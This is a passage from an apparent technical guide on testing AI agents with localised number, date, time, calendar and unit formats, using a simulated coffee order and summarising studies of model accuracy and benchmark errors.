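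Leaving an answer untranslated can be just as harmful. The German word for rook is Turm, so the English chess move Rd5 becomes Td5 in German notation. If the expected answer remains Rd5, a correct German answer fails. Reference values can also be wrong when no translation is involved, such as some dates in Rayyan, a dataset of publication records.

The researchers audited 165 questions in each of five languages, using simple programs, language models that each judged one aspect, and human linguists. They then ran three models as agents on the original and audited versions. Scores rose by 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points. The largest gain was in Hindi, where Claude Opus 4.6 went from 29.7% to 62.4%. It scored 79.4% in English, so the test had caused much of the apparent weakness in Hindi.

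The lion cub accounts for only a tiny part of that gain. The reviewers edited between 81% and 100% of the tasks in each language, and they also removed clumsy wording, text in the wrong language and answers that had slipped into the questions. For one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the result changed after the audit in 67.9% of cases where the reviewers had found a mismatch between question and answer, and in 40.6% of cases where they had found clumsy wording. These figures give only a rough ranking of which corrections mattered most, because many tasks had several problems and some results would have changed anyway on a second attempt.

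Some of the corrections would be wrong in a metamorphic test. In one Korean question about returning bottles on a road trip, the reviewers replaced American highways with Korean routes, converted the units and changed the date. These changes make the question more natural for a Korean reader but create a new task with its own answer. The audit also left attached files in English, so an agent reading a price list in one of them would still see English formats.

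Shared names cause trouble when a machine translates each text separately. If the offers call a product "Hochlandkaffee" and the order tool knows it only as "Bergkaffee", the agent will order a product that doesn't exist. Kuang and colleagues designed BabelArena's workflow to prevent this. The benchmark contains 699 tasks in 23 languages. A language model first runs the original benchmark to find every piece of text that the software uses, and which pieces have to agree. It then gives each one of three labels:

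- keep exactly, for identifiers, codes and the names of tools;
- translate freely, for instructions and descriptions;
- translate once and reuse, for product names, cities and any term the checker looks for.

BabelArena labels dates "keep exactly". This keeps the tasks working, but the benchmark doesn't test date formats. A format test needs a fourth label for values that a program should rewrite by a fixed rule.

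After translation, three models from different developers separately run the original and translated versions side by side. They check that nothing is missing, names and references match, the meaning is intact, and the same actions lead to the same results and verdicts. Human reviewers go through every problem found by at least one model, discard the false alarms, and send the real errors back for correction. When no errors remain, the reviewers try out a random sample of tasks and sign off on the translation.

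The researchers tested the workflow on 40 tasks translated into Chinese. With separate translation, eight tasks had broken references and two behaved differently from the original. Reusing translations of shared terms reduced these counts to three and one. The full workflow left one broken reference and no difference in behaviour, but used 3.35 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as separate translation. With only 40 tasks, the drop from three broken references to one could be due to chance. The remaining error shows that a reviewed environment can still have faults.

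The choice of translator may also favour some agents. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested models on mathematics questions translated into Greek, some by humans and others by a commercial model from the family that had written the models' training material. Before the Greek training, one model scored 95.6% on the human translations and 90.7% on the machine ones. The three trained versions did slightly better on the machine translations, apparently because they were used to that style of Greek. BabelArena's translator is a Qwen model, and two of the five agents it compares run on Qwen models. Nobody has shown that this helped them, but a small set of human translations would make it possible to check.

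### Accepting the environment and the checker

Before the first real run, the tester should confirm that the changed run is actually different. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent four hours generating answers in files labelled as if their model's reasoning were on, when a default setting had switched it off. Nothing crashed, and they noticed only because a figure that had been 24% came out at 1.1% in a fresh baseline. For a format test, the tester can save the page or tool response as the agent received it and check that it contains the changed format, such as 1.250,00.

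In the next check, a program reads each price, date and weight from the changed environment, converts it to the standard stored form and compares it with the database. This also exposes harmful rounding, such as A's 40 kg lot displayed as 88 lb.

The program that converts back should not share code with the one that wrote the page. If both use the same wrong factor for pounds, the errors cancel, as they did in Allen's example of metres converted to feet and back. Errors also cancel if both programs put the month first. Supplier B's delivery date of 3 April then appears on the German page as 04.03.2027. The conversion back still gives 3 April, but a German reader sees 4 March and thinks B delivers on time.

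Translated sentences need a similar check. For the airline tasks, Chen required every number, date, flight code and identifier in the English text to appear unchanged in the Chinese text. A format test changes some values on purpose, so the program should compare them after conversion. This catches a lost or altered limit, but not a change from "at least 40 kg" to "at most 40 kg".

A person should therefore also solve the task by hand, using only what the agent can see. For the coffee order, that means reading the German request and offers, choosing a supplier and filling in the form. They may find that no label says which date format the field expects, or that a truncated column hides the last digits of the price. If an informed human can't finish the order, the agent's failure is weak evidence about how well it reads numbers. Kim and colleagues similarly asked their reviewers to work through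 the solution, including searching the web in the target language.

Finally, the tester has to test the checker on cases whose verdict is known. Chen used such cases for τ-bench. The reference solution must pass. A run that does nothing must fail, and a run in which the agent states the right result without changing the database must also fail. Scoring a finished run twice must give the same verdict. This check would have revealed the database fault immediately.

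For the coffee order, the tester would add a correct order entered in each convention, including one on a form that takes pounds, and a correct reply in each user's convention. The checker must accept all of these. The tester should also submit plausible errors that the checker must reject, such as an order that the German parser has stored as 99,000 euros, or a delivery date of 3 January instead of 1 March.

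To test such checks, Chen deliberately broke the checker in seven ways, with several versions of each. The checks detected 54 of the 57 cases in which the broken checker demonstrably behaved differently from the sound one. The three misses were the same fault in three settings. In each, the checker hid its own internal errors. Another fault made the checker compare required text too literally. Only one check caught it, by submitting a correct answer in another accepted spelling.

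## Decimal marks, digit grouping and numerals

The simplest change to make in such a shop is to the punctuation of its numbers, because nobody has to translate anything.

Britain, the United States and India use a point as the decimal mark, while Germany, France and much of Latin America use a comma. The General Conference on Weights and Measures, which oversees the metric system, allows both. Its 2003 resolution, CGPM (2003), also reaffirms a 1948 rule that neither mark may separate groups of digits. If everyone followed that rule and grouped digits with spaces, 1.250 could only mean one and a quarter. But British sites group with commas, German sites with points, French sites with narrow spaces and Swiss sites often with apostrophes.

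Group sizes vary too. The Unicode Consortium's specification for number formats allows the last group to differ from the others, as in the Indian 12,34,56,789, and also covers groups of four, as in 1,0000,0000. Some languages leave short numbers ungrouped. According to *numbers*, a documentation page for programmers, Polish uses a separator only above 9999. Supplier A's price would therefore appear on a Polish page as 1250, with no separator to misread, so a Polish test of separators needs a price of at least 10,000.

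A few writing systems also have their own digits, but a locale doesn't necessarily use them by default. Unicode CLDR's *Numbering Systems* gives the example of Tamil, which uses Latin digits by default and Tamil digits as an alternative. A tester who switches a page to Tamil will still see 1, 2 and 3, and has to request Tamil digits with the locale code ta-u-nu-tamldec.

A page's language doesn't determine its number format. Unicode CLDR's *Number Symbols* advises contributors that English text in countries such as Germany often follows British or American formats. An English page from a German supplier may therefore show the same price as 1,250 or 1.250.

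### Strings that settle their own reading

Some written numbers have only one possible value, whatever country they come from. For example, 1.234,56 contains two different marks, and the decimal mark always comes last, so it must be the comma. Other numbers can be read with either a decimal point or a decimal comma.

| String | Value in British notation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1.234,56 | 1,234.56 | The last of two different marks is the decimal mark |
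| 1.234.567 | 1,234,567 | A number has only one decimal mark, so a repeated mark must group |
| 990,00 | 990.00 | The last group would need three digits, and only two follow the comma |
| 0.250 | 0.25 | A grouped number doesn't start with a lone zero |
| 1.234 | 1.234 or 1,234 | Nothing in the string decides |
| 12,500 | 12.5 or 12,500 | Nothing in the string decides |

These rules assume that the writer groups digits in threes and uses one convention throughout. The ambiguous strings all have one to three digits, then a single mark, then exactly three more digits.

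Ambiguous strings such as 1.234 make the better test. An agent can work out 1.234,56 from the string alone, but to read 1.234 it has to use the rest of the page, and an agent that falls back on English conventions will get a different amount. Software also tends to fail more visibly on unambiguous strings. Python's float function, which turns text into a number, stops with an error on "1.250,00" but converts "1.250" to 1.25. An agent that pastes the second string into a script has produced a silent error, a wrong value that passes into later steps with no error message. The scorer that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found misreading Greek numbers also raised no error, and they point out that no English-language test would have exposed the problem.

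As with ambiguous dates, a page showing 1.250 needs some evidence of the convention, such as a delivery charge of 12,50 €. Both 1.250 and 1.250,00 belong in a test because they distinguish two faults. An agent that fails on both can't handle German numbers, while one that fails only on 1.250 probably assumed the English convention.

A German parser that follows the Unicode Consortium's advice on reading typed numbers can store 990.00 as 99,000 euros. The advice is to rule out the locale's grouping mark, which in German is the period, as a decimal mark and then ignore it. The specification also recommends showing the number back to the user in the local format before using it. In a shop that does this, the agent will see 99.000,00 € on the confirmation page and can correct the order. The tester should decide whether the simulated shop has such a page, since it makes the task easier.

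### A price of 1.250 euros

Many shops leave out the cents on round prices, so supplier A's price on the German page becomes 1.250 €, next to 980 € for B, 990 € for C and 700 € for D. C is still the correct choice, but an agent that reads A's price as 1.25 euros will order from A. In the British base run, where the page shows €1,250, the same agent orders from C. Because the supplier differs between the two runs, the unchanged-outcome relation fails and the test exposes the misreading.

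Suppose C has sold out and the user needs a single lot. A is the only supplier left that can deliver enough coffee in time, so an agent should order from A whether it thinks the price is 1,250 euros or 1.25. Both runs end with the same correct order, so the checker passes both and the test misses the error.

Small changes to the offers decide whether the misreading shows:

| Version of the task | Correct outcome | Outcome if the agent drops the thousands | Does the order reveal it? |
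|---|---|---|---|
| All four suppliers | C | A | Yes |
| C sold out | A | A | No |
| C costs 1.190 € instead of 990 € | C | C | No |
| C sold out, budget of 1,000 euros | No order | A | Yes |

In the third version, the agent misreads both prices, as 1.19 and 1.25, but dividing every price by a thousand doesn't change which is lowest. If all of a shop's prices lie between 1,000 and 10,000 euros, the agent's choice of supplier therefore can't reveal this error. The tester needs suitable offers on both sides of 1,000 euros, or a limit that only the true price exceeds.

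A checker can catch some masked errors by examining more than the choice of supplier. If the agent tells the user that the coffee costs €1.25, or types 1,25 into a price field, the misreading is visible even though the order is right. If the agent copies "1.250 €" unchanged, the misreading stays hidden.

If a German page offers 40 kg of coffee for €1.250, a capable agent may reject the English reading of €1.25 without noticing that the page is German. That price would be about three cents per kilogram, and euro prices rarely have three decimals. Weights are a harder test because three decimals are normal for them. A lot of 1.250 kg is a small bag on a British page and more than a tonne on a German one, and a coffee dealer might sell both.

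### Separators in translation

Earlier translation systems also made these mistakes. *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) put random numbers into template sentences and checked whether two commercial systems and one research system translated the numbers correctly. The separator test had about 35 sentences. From English into German, the three systems passed 83.3%, 80.0% and 80.0% of them. From German into English, one commercial system passed 97.1%, the other 68.5% and the research system 65.7%. Between English and Chinese, which use the same marks, both commercial systems passed every sentence.

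A common error was leaving a separator unchanged. Both commercial systems translated a distance of 9,756.001 miles into German as 9.756.001, which a German reader takes to be more than nine million. All three systems left a German flight time of 85,619 hours, about three and a half days, unchanged in English, where it means nearly ten years. An agent makes the same mistake when it copies an amount unchanged from a British price list into a German form.

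Small language models still have trouble localising numbers. In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) tested five models with at most about seven billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The models translated sentences between English and German, drawn from European Parliament debates, medicines documents and news commentary. Each number, date or time could earn one point for the right value and another for the right local format.

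Kaye then tried adding the rules to the prompt, including that German uses a comma as its decimal mark and a point to separate groups of digits. These are the scores for numbers alone, in percent:

| Model | English to German | With rules | German to English | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2 | 91.7 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 80.3 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 74.0 | 67.8 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
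| SalamandraTA-7B | 43.1 | 46.8 | 30.4 | 31.2 |
| SalamandraTA-2B | 22.0 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 42.6 |

The rules helped three models, hurt TowerInstruct and made no real difference to the best one. Across numbers, dates and times, they raised the average from 50.3% to 53.3%. This gain narrowly misses the study's own significance threshold (p = 0.0106 against 0.0083), although Kaye describes the improvement as statistically significant. When the prompt also named the locales, en_GB and de_DE, the rules raised the average from 49.8% to 53.8%, which meets the threshold. Naming the locales had little effect by itself, improving 66 of 120 results and worsening 52.

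Two more elaborate methods did worse than a plain request to translate. Asking the models to work step by step lowered the average to 40.2%, and having them extract the values for a separate program to convert lowered it to 26.9%. With the second method, the Salamandra models often returned a sentence resembling the prompt's example instead of the values. The scoring also gave no credit to translations that spelled out a date in words, even when the date was correct, so the low scores don't show how often the models misread values.

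### Arithmetic in six formats

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested number formats without involving translation. They gave nine models 336 sums, differences, products and quotients written in six number formats. Four of the models were large (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B), and the other five had between four and eight billion parameters.

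When models could answer in any format, most large ones handled all six formats fairly well, though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored consistently low on formatted numbers. Accuracy fell further when the answer had to match the question's format, and it was lowest for the German format, which swaps the point and comma.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the format from the effects of number length, operation and prompt wording. It estimates how the format changes the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The last column below converts those estimates into accuracy on a problem that an AI model would solve 95% of the time in the English format.

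| Format | Share of formatted numbers in training text | Odds compared with English format | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 1 | 95% |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3% | 0.37 | 88% |
| 922'436,38 | 2.1% | 0.28 | 84% |
| 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | 0.26 | 83% |
| 922 436,38 | 10.2% | 0.23 | 82% |
| 922.436,38 | 6.6% | 0.10 | 66% |

The shares come from samples of four public collections of training text, which may differ from the commercial models' training data. The shares also exclude every string that fits more than one format, such as 1.250.

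Frequency explains part of the result. The English format is by far the most common and the easiest, but the apostrophe format is the rarest and not the hardest. Reddy and colleagues noticed that many strings with points between groups of digits in the training text were internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic, and suggest that this confuses the models. The German format may also be hard because it swaps the meanings of the English comma and point, so a whole number such as 4.359 looks like a valid English decimal. The format with a space and a decimal point avoids this conflict and had the smallest loss, but the Indian format also avoids it and was still among the harder ones.

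The way a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 split 922.436,38 into 922, 436 and 38 with the marks between them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro makes every digit a separate token. In the statistical model, one additional token per digit cuts the odds of a correct answer by about 40%. Splitting every digit can't fully explain Gemini's low scores, because Qwen3-4B does the same and did best of the small models. Olmo 3 7B, which keeps up to three digits together, never scored above 40%.

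The researchers tested two remedies: a hint naming the decimal and grouping marks, and a pair of solved examples in the same format. The examples worked much better, raising accuracy by 20 to 60%. Reddy and colleagues call the hint's effect negligible, but their estimates can be read as showing some benefit. Requiring an answer in the same format roughly halved the odds of success, and adding the hint brought them almost back to the level of the prompt that accepted any format. For an agent, examples would naturally go in the tool description or beside a form field, but these experiments don't show whether they would help as much there.

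### Other digits

The same researchers rewrote their problems in 20 other numeral systems. All four large models correctly converted every Bengali, Devanagari and Thai number in the test into ordinary digits. Calculating in these numeral systems was much harder, and average accuracy over all 20 fell by 66 to 87%. That average includes very rare scripts, such as Osmanya, in which the models often got nothing right. Accuracy fell least with Perso-Arabic digits.

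The models also had to write their answers in the same digits, so some of the loss may come from writing the digits rather than reading them. Naming the script in the prompt didn't help. Translating the operator's name into a matching language helped, and the best results came from a prompt that also listed which digit corresponds to which. An agent can similarly convert the digits before calculating. A test can check this by comparing a task where the agent only copies a Devanagari price with one where it must add the delivery charge.

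### From single questions to agents

Wang et al., Kaye et al. and Reddy et al. all gave systems one sentence or one calculation at a time. None of the systems had an environment to act in, and Reddy et al. deliberately left out tool calls. Their results are useful for choosing test cases. German separators should come first because they caused the largest losses, and the test should cover both reading and typing amounts. As with units, each model needs its own test.

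The error rates in Reddy and colleagues' experiment don't carry over to agents. A wrong answer there may come from a misread number or a slip in the arithmetic, and multiplication alone cut the odds of success by about 95%. Choosing a supplier requires only a comparison. An agent can also check a price against the others on the page, notice a strange total on the confirmation page or pass the number to a parser set to the right locale. But it may read dozens of amounts in one task, and one misread price is enough to send the order to the wrong supplier. The models tested were also older or much smaller than those that now run the best agents.

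An agent can get a wrong price without misreading anything. Oracle (2014) warned in a guide to its Solaris operating system that computers frequently misinterpret data files with local number formats moved from a machine with a different locale. If an agent downloads a German price list and opens it in a spreadsheet program with British settings, the program may turn 1.250 into 1.25. The agent then compares the numbers correctly and orders from A. To test this, the tester has to supply the offers as a file and let the agent open it with its usual tools.

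## Date and time formats

A misread date is harder for an agent to spot than an absurdly low price. If the agent reads 04/03/2027 as 3 April instead of 4 March, the result is still a plausible delivery date.

When a test changes only the format of a date, the agent should still store the same date. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists date format changes among the environment changes that a robust agent should withstand.

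### Day, month and year

British and German dates start with the day, American dates with the month, and Chinese and Japanese dates with the year. The ISO form 2027-03-04 is unambiguous in practice, because hardly anyone writes the year, day and month in that order. Dots usually mean that the day comes first, as in the German 04.03.2027, but both British and American dates use slashes, so 04/03/2027 can mean 4 March or 3 April.

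A two-digit year adds a third reading. 04/03/27 can mean 4 March 2027, 3 April 2027 or, with the year first, 27 March 2004. Any two-digit year up to 31 can also be a day, so current dates will have this ambiguity until the end of 2031. Software also fills in the missing century by rule. Python turns 69 to 99 into 1969 to 1999, and 00 to 68 into 2000 to 2068. If a contract gives the end of a fifty-year lease as 01/03/77, a Python script will read the year as 1977 instead of 2077.

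### How many dates change meaning

Swapping the day and month goes unnoticed only if the day is 12 or lower, which is true of 144 dates in a 365-day year. Twelve of these, such as 3 March (03/03), read the same both ways. The other 132, or 36% of the year, turn into a different date. The remaining 221 dates have a day above 12, so a strict parser that expects the wrong order will reject them.

Swapping the day and month moves a date by between 27 days (from 3 February to 2 March) and 323 days (from 12 January to 1 December), but that doesn't always change the outcome. With a deadline of 4 March, 19 dates that are on time become late when swapped, such as 4 January, which becomes 1 April. Another 19 dates that are late appear to be on time. For a random delivery date, the chance that a swap changes whether it meets this deadline is therefore only 38 in 365, or about 10%.

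The tester should therefore choose the dates by hand:

- a pair such as 04/03 and 03/04, which change places around the deadline, to expose a swap;
- a date such as 03/03, which reads the same both ways, as a control. An agent that fails here has some other problem;
- a date such as 25/03, but only where the page should contain evidence of the convention.

### The coffee order in numeric dates

Suppose the British page spells out months in the base run and uses numeric dates in the changed run. In both runs, the user asks for at least 40 kg by 4 March 2027.

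| Supplier | Offer | Date on the page | Day first (correct) | Month first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,250.00; 40 kg | 04/03/2027 | 4 March, on time | 3 April, late |
| B | €980.00; 40 kg | 03/04/2027 | 3 April, late | 4 March, on time |
| C | €990.00; 45 kg | 01/03/2027 | 1 March, on time | 3 January, on time |
| D | €700.00; 30 kg | 01/03/2027 | 1 March, on time | 3 January, on time |

The correct choice is still C. An agent that reads the dates with the month first orders from B, because B then appears to be on time and ten euros cheaper.

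The price comparison can hide this error. C costs less per kilogram, at 22.00 euros against 24.50 for B, so an agent that compares unit prices will choose C even if it misreads every date. Lowering B's price to 860 euros, or 21.50 per kilogram, makes B cheaper, but C remains the correct answer because B still delivers late.

The environment's clock can also help the agent notice that it has misread a date. If the clock shows a day in February 2027, a delivery date of 3 January has already passed. Setting the clock to December 2026 removes this clue.

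An agent that misreads every date in the same way can still choose wrongly, because swapping days and months can reverse the order of two dates. If the user also writes the deadline as 04/03/2027, an agent that reads the month first will think it has until 3 April. All four deliveries then seem to be on time, and the agent still orders from B.

Indirect evidence suggests that agents may favour month-first dates. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched 11 widely used sets of English test questions for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. American forms made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of the matches. Excluding spelling, American forms were still the majority in eight of the 11 sets. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on questions whose answers depend on the country, without naming a country. The models often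 gave American norms even when the question was not in English. Neither study counted how often models swapped the day and month.

### Clock times and other calendars

The time 5:30 PM on the 12-hour clock is 17:30 on the 24-hour clock. If an agent scheduling a delivery for 5:30 PM drops the "PM" and types 5:30 into a 24-hour field, the delivery is booked for early morning. Dropping the marker gives the wrong time from 1 PM to midnight and from 12:00 to 12:59 AM, which is half the day. Good test times therefore include 5:30 PM and 12:30 AM, while 9:15 AM tests very little because it is the same time without the marker.

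In Kaye's translation experiment, the best of the five small models was worse at dates and times than at numbers. From English to German, it scored 92.2% on numbers, 81.4% on dates and 72.9% on times. The scorer accepted both the British and the American reading of a date, so a translation that swapped the day and month still earned the point for the right value.

The same model scored 74.7% on times when translating from German to English, but only 37.7% when the prompt named British English as the target. The scorer may have caused the drop, because British texts often use the 24-hour clock and a general English setting expects AM and PM. A translation that kept 17:30 would then lose the format point, worth half the total, and the score did fall by almost exactly half. Kaye doesn't examine this explanation.

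Some locales also use a different calendar. Thai dates commonly number years in the Buddhist era, which is 543 years ahead of the Gregorian calendar, so A's delivery date becomes 4 March 2570. An agent that compares 2570 with 2027 without converting will reject every offer as too late.

The Islamic (Hijri) calendar has lunar months, so the day and month change as well. In Saudi Arabia's official version, 4 March 2027 is 25 Ramadan 1448, but other countries may begin the month a day earlier or later. The tester has to choose one conversion table in advance, because a one-day difference determines whether A is on time.

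### Accuracy by format

Several studies have measured how well models handle dates written in different formats, all using single questions and no tools. *DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, all since superseded, on 190 questions in seven date formats. Four people graded the answers and separated misread dates from faulty reasoning about correctly read dates. Accuracy was 57% for dates like "1616, April 23" and 54% for "23April1616". It was 34% and 31% for formats that number the days of the year, such as 113/1616 and 1616/113. When asked for the date six months before 273/2040, GPT-4o answered "March 273/2039".

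These differences may not be due to format alone. Since 190 isn't divisible by seven, the researchers can't have asked every question in every format, and some formats may have received harder questions. They also write 23 April 1616 as 113/1616, but 1616 was a leap year, so the day number should be 114. Their expected answer to the question about 2040, another leap year, is 30 March when it should be 29 March. If other answers contain the same error, the graders marked some correct dates as wrong.

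*Date Fragments*, a larger study by some of the same researchers, tested ten models on three tasks using 6,500 examples. The models correctly judged whether two differently written dates were the same 88% to 97% of the time. They did much worse at adding and subtracting days (24% to 65%) and at recalling a fact tied to a date, such as which team a footballer played for (9% to 53%), although recalling a fact also depends on general knowledge.

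The researchers also compared six date formats on the recall questions. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 59% to 62% for dates with separators, such as 14/03/2025, and 47% to 49% for dates without them, such as 14032025. These figures can't all be right, because the study reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 53.2% on the recall task as a whole but at least 61.2% on each of the six formats that make up the task. Sixteen of the 36 scores by format also appear elsewhere in the study, identical to two decimal places, as scores for something else. Separators probably do help, since the results of Bhatia and colleagues also suggest this, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

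### Accuracy by language

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* presents the same group's next benchmark, MultiTempBench. The researchers translated 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a West African language. They wrote each question in four date formats per language, for 15,000 examples in total. The Chinese questions include a version in the traditional lunar calendar, and the Arabic and Hausa questions include one in the Islamic calendar.

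These are the scores of five of the models, in percent:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Arabic | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.3 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.7 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 57.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 66.3 | 62.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 54.7 | 46.0 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 9.0 |

All five did worst in Hausa. Oddly, GPT-4o scored 17 points higher on the Arabic versions of the questions than on the English ones. Part of the difference may come from the grading, which GPT-4o also did. Its grades matched the majority of human graders 87% of the time.

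The researchers report accuracy by language, not by format, so the effect of the Islamic and lunar calendars is unknown. Their description of the Hausa format is also inconsistent. One example has an Islamic month with an Islamic year, 3 Ramadan 1445, but the appendix describes Islamic months with Gregorian years. A date like 3 Ramadan 2023 would mix two calendars, so a wrong answer would be poor evidence that a model can't handle Islamic dates.

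### Split dates or a poor sense of time

The two studies differ over the cause of the errors. *Date Fragments* attributed much of the problem to how tokenisers split dates. Given 10271606, which stands for 27 October 1606, OLMo's tokeniser produces 10, 27, 16 and 06, which keeps the day and month whole. Llama 3's produces 102, 716 and 06, and Llama 2's splits off every digit. The researchers scored this fragmentation from 0 to 1, with penalties for broken components, lost separators and extra tokens. Models tended to be less accurate where fragmentation was greater, with a correlation of −0.61 across historical periods and −0.42 across formats. The correlation across formats depends on the doubtful results by format.

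Larger models seemed to repair the damage in earlier layers. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer of a model to tell whether two dates were the same. For dates up to 2010, it succeeded from layer 4 in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from layer 12 in one with 0.5 billion. The pattern did not hold for dates from 2010 to 2025, where the 7-billion model needed 17 layers and the 1.5-billion model needed 16.

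The MultiTempBench study tested a second explanation, how well a model represents time internally. The researchers measured how accurately a linear formula could recover the year from a model's internal state. If the years lie along a line, this may make the model better at counting forwards and backwards. The study then compared the two explanations in a regression on 285,000 answers. In English, German and Chinese, the linear representation predicted accuracy and splitting had almost no effect. In Arabic and Hausa, splitting was the stronger predictor. In date arithmetic, the correlation between splitting and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.17 in English.

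This makes splitting a plausible reason why some models do worse than others in Hausa, but it doesn't explain why Hausa is harder than English, because every tokeniser the researchers examined damages ordinary Gregorian dates less in Hausa than in English. All these results are also correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that two languages are a small basis for a claim about languages with little training text.

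The dispute matters less for testing agents than it seems, because both studies accept either reading of an ambiguous date and so don't measure whether a model swaps the day and month. A model that correctly splits 04/03/2027 into 04, 03 and 2027 still has to work out which number is the month.

### Inferring the order from other dates

Ignat, Pouliquen and colleagues, in *Extending an Information Extraction Tool Set to Central and Eastern European Languages*, describe a program that worked out the order of ambiguous dates for the European Commission before its enlargement in 2004. The program worked in three steps:

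1. It checked whether the numbers allow only one order. In 12/31/03, the 31 can't be a month, so the month comes first.
2. If a date such as 01/02/03 fitted both orders, it searched the rest of the document. If it found 12/31/03 there, it read 01/02/03 as 2 January.
3. If nothing settled the question, it assumed that the day comes first. The user could change this default.

On a set of English texts, the program found every complete date and made no errors, although Ignat and colleagues don't say how many of those dates were ambiguous.

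The second step works well when a document contains varied dates. If dates are spread evenly over the year, a single date leaves the order of day and month open 39% of the time (144 out of 365). Two independent dates both leave it open 16% of the time, and four do so only 2% of the time. But dates on a real page often cluster. All four suppliers in the coffee order deliver in the first days of a month, so none of their dates shows which order is used.

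The inference also fails if a page has several authors. On a marketplace, supplier B might be American and add "order by 02/15/2027" to its offer, while A's offer says "order by 15/02/2027". B's delivery date of 03/04/2027 then means 4 March, and with B's price at 860 euros, B becomes the correct choice. An agent that assumes one date format for the whole page will misread one supplier's dates. To test this, the tester has to put evidence of the format in each offer and work out the correct supplier again. The tester also has to decide beforehand whether an agent without any evidence should ask or guess.

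Sometimes dates are corrupted before the agent sees them. If someone opens a British price list in a spreadsheet program with American settings, the program stores 04/03/2027 as 3 April but leaves 25/03/2027 as text, because there is no month 25. If the program then exports its dates in ISO form, A's delivery date becomes 2027-04-03, which is unambiguous but wrong, because the price list meant 4 March.

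### When the reference dates are wrong

The Rayyan dataset, which researchers use to test data-cleaning software, has a similar problem in its answer key. It contains a table of 1,000 publication records with errors and a second version that serves as the answer key. The two versions differ in 948 cells, 722 of which are dates.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) found in *Cleaning or Recalling?* that all 722 date differences follow one rule. The supposedly faulty table writes dates as month, day, year, and the reference writes them as day, year, month. For example, 1 January 2013 is 1/1/13 in the supposedly faulty table and 1/13/01 in the reference, which an American reader would take for 13 January 2001. By the same rule, 2 April 2015 would change from 4/2/15 to 2/15/04 and look like 15 February 2004.

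Yang and colleagues compared a sample of the dates with PubMed, a public database of medical publications, and matched 44 of them to an article by its title. The year in the "faulty" table agreed with PubMed in 42 of these cases, and the year in the reference disagreed in 43. The check covers only the year, and nobody has documented exactly which event the date column records, but the evidence clearly favors the "faulty" table.

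Software scores higher against the reference when it damages the dates. TabClean, a system that writes its own cleaning programs, received credit for 461 repairs, 434 (94%) of which reproduced the date conversion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model that edited the table directly, scored almost nothing on a closely related version of the data. In one cell, it replaced "Mar-22" with 0003-3022, which is the journal's correct serial number according to PubMed. A spreadsheet had apparently read that number as March 3022. The model received no credit because the reference has "22-Mar".

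Page ranges also turned into dates, with 70-6 becoming "Jun-70". The same can happen to a product code that looks like a date when an agent opens a price list as a file. The tester can include a code such as 03-04 in the list and check whether it reaches the order unchanged.

A date checker needs to compare days, not strings. Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote correct answers to DROP, a set of reading questions, using another valid spelling, date or time format. The official exact-match scorer accepted 100% of the original answers but only 33.3% of the rewritten ones, though the size of the drop is very uncertain (between 36 and 92 points). Converting both the answer and the reference to the standard stored form before comparing them avoids these false rejections, as it does for prices.

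## Measurement units and currencies

A misread unit can change a weight by a factor of two or a thousand. The error can't be detected from the number alone, because a value such as 66.14 is a normal weight in both pounds and kilograms.

Suppose the British shop starts to show its weights in pounds, while the user still asks for at least 40 kg. Like a program that only checks whether the number is at least 40, an agent that ignores the unit orders D's 66.14 lb, which is about 30 kg, 10 kg less than the user asked for.

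Other units lead to other mistakes:

| Unit on the page | A and B | C | D | Order from an agent that ignores the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilograms | 40 | 45 | 30 | C (correct) |
| Pounds | 88.18 | 99.21 | 66.14 | D |
| Grams | 40000 | 45000 | 30000 | D |
| Tonnes | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.030 | None |

With tonnes, every lot seems far too small, so the agent reports that no supplier qualifies, which the user will probably question. Pounds and grams make the more useful test because nobody questions an order from D until the coffee arrives. The tester should write the gram figures without a separator, since a failure on 40,000 g could come from the comma instead of the unit.

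The test does not catch an agent that mistakes pounds for kilograms if the agent compares prices by weight. C costs 9.98 euros per pound and D costs 10.58, so the agent picks C with or without the error. To catch the error, the tester can limit each customer to one lot and cut D's price to 640 euros. D is then cheapest in total and by weight, but C is still correct because D's lot is too small.

### Exact factors and rounded values

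One pound is exactly 0.45359237 kg, but a weight in kilograms almost never converts to a round number of pounds. Rounding A's lot to 88 lb put it below the limit. Rounding to two decimals doesn't prevent this, because an agent that converts 88.18 lb back to kilograms gets 39.998 kg, two grams less than the user asked for.

If C has sold out, ordering from A anyway and refusing to order can both be defended, so the task now has two right answers.

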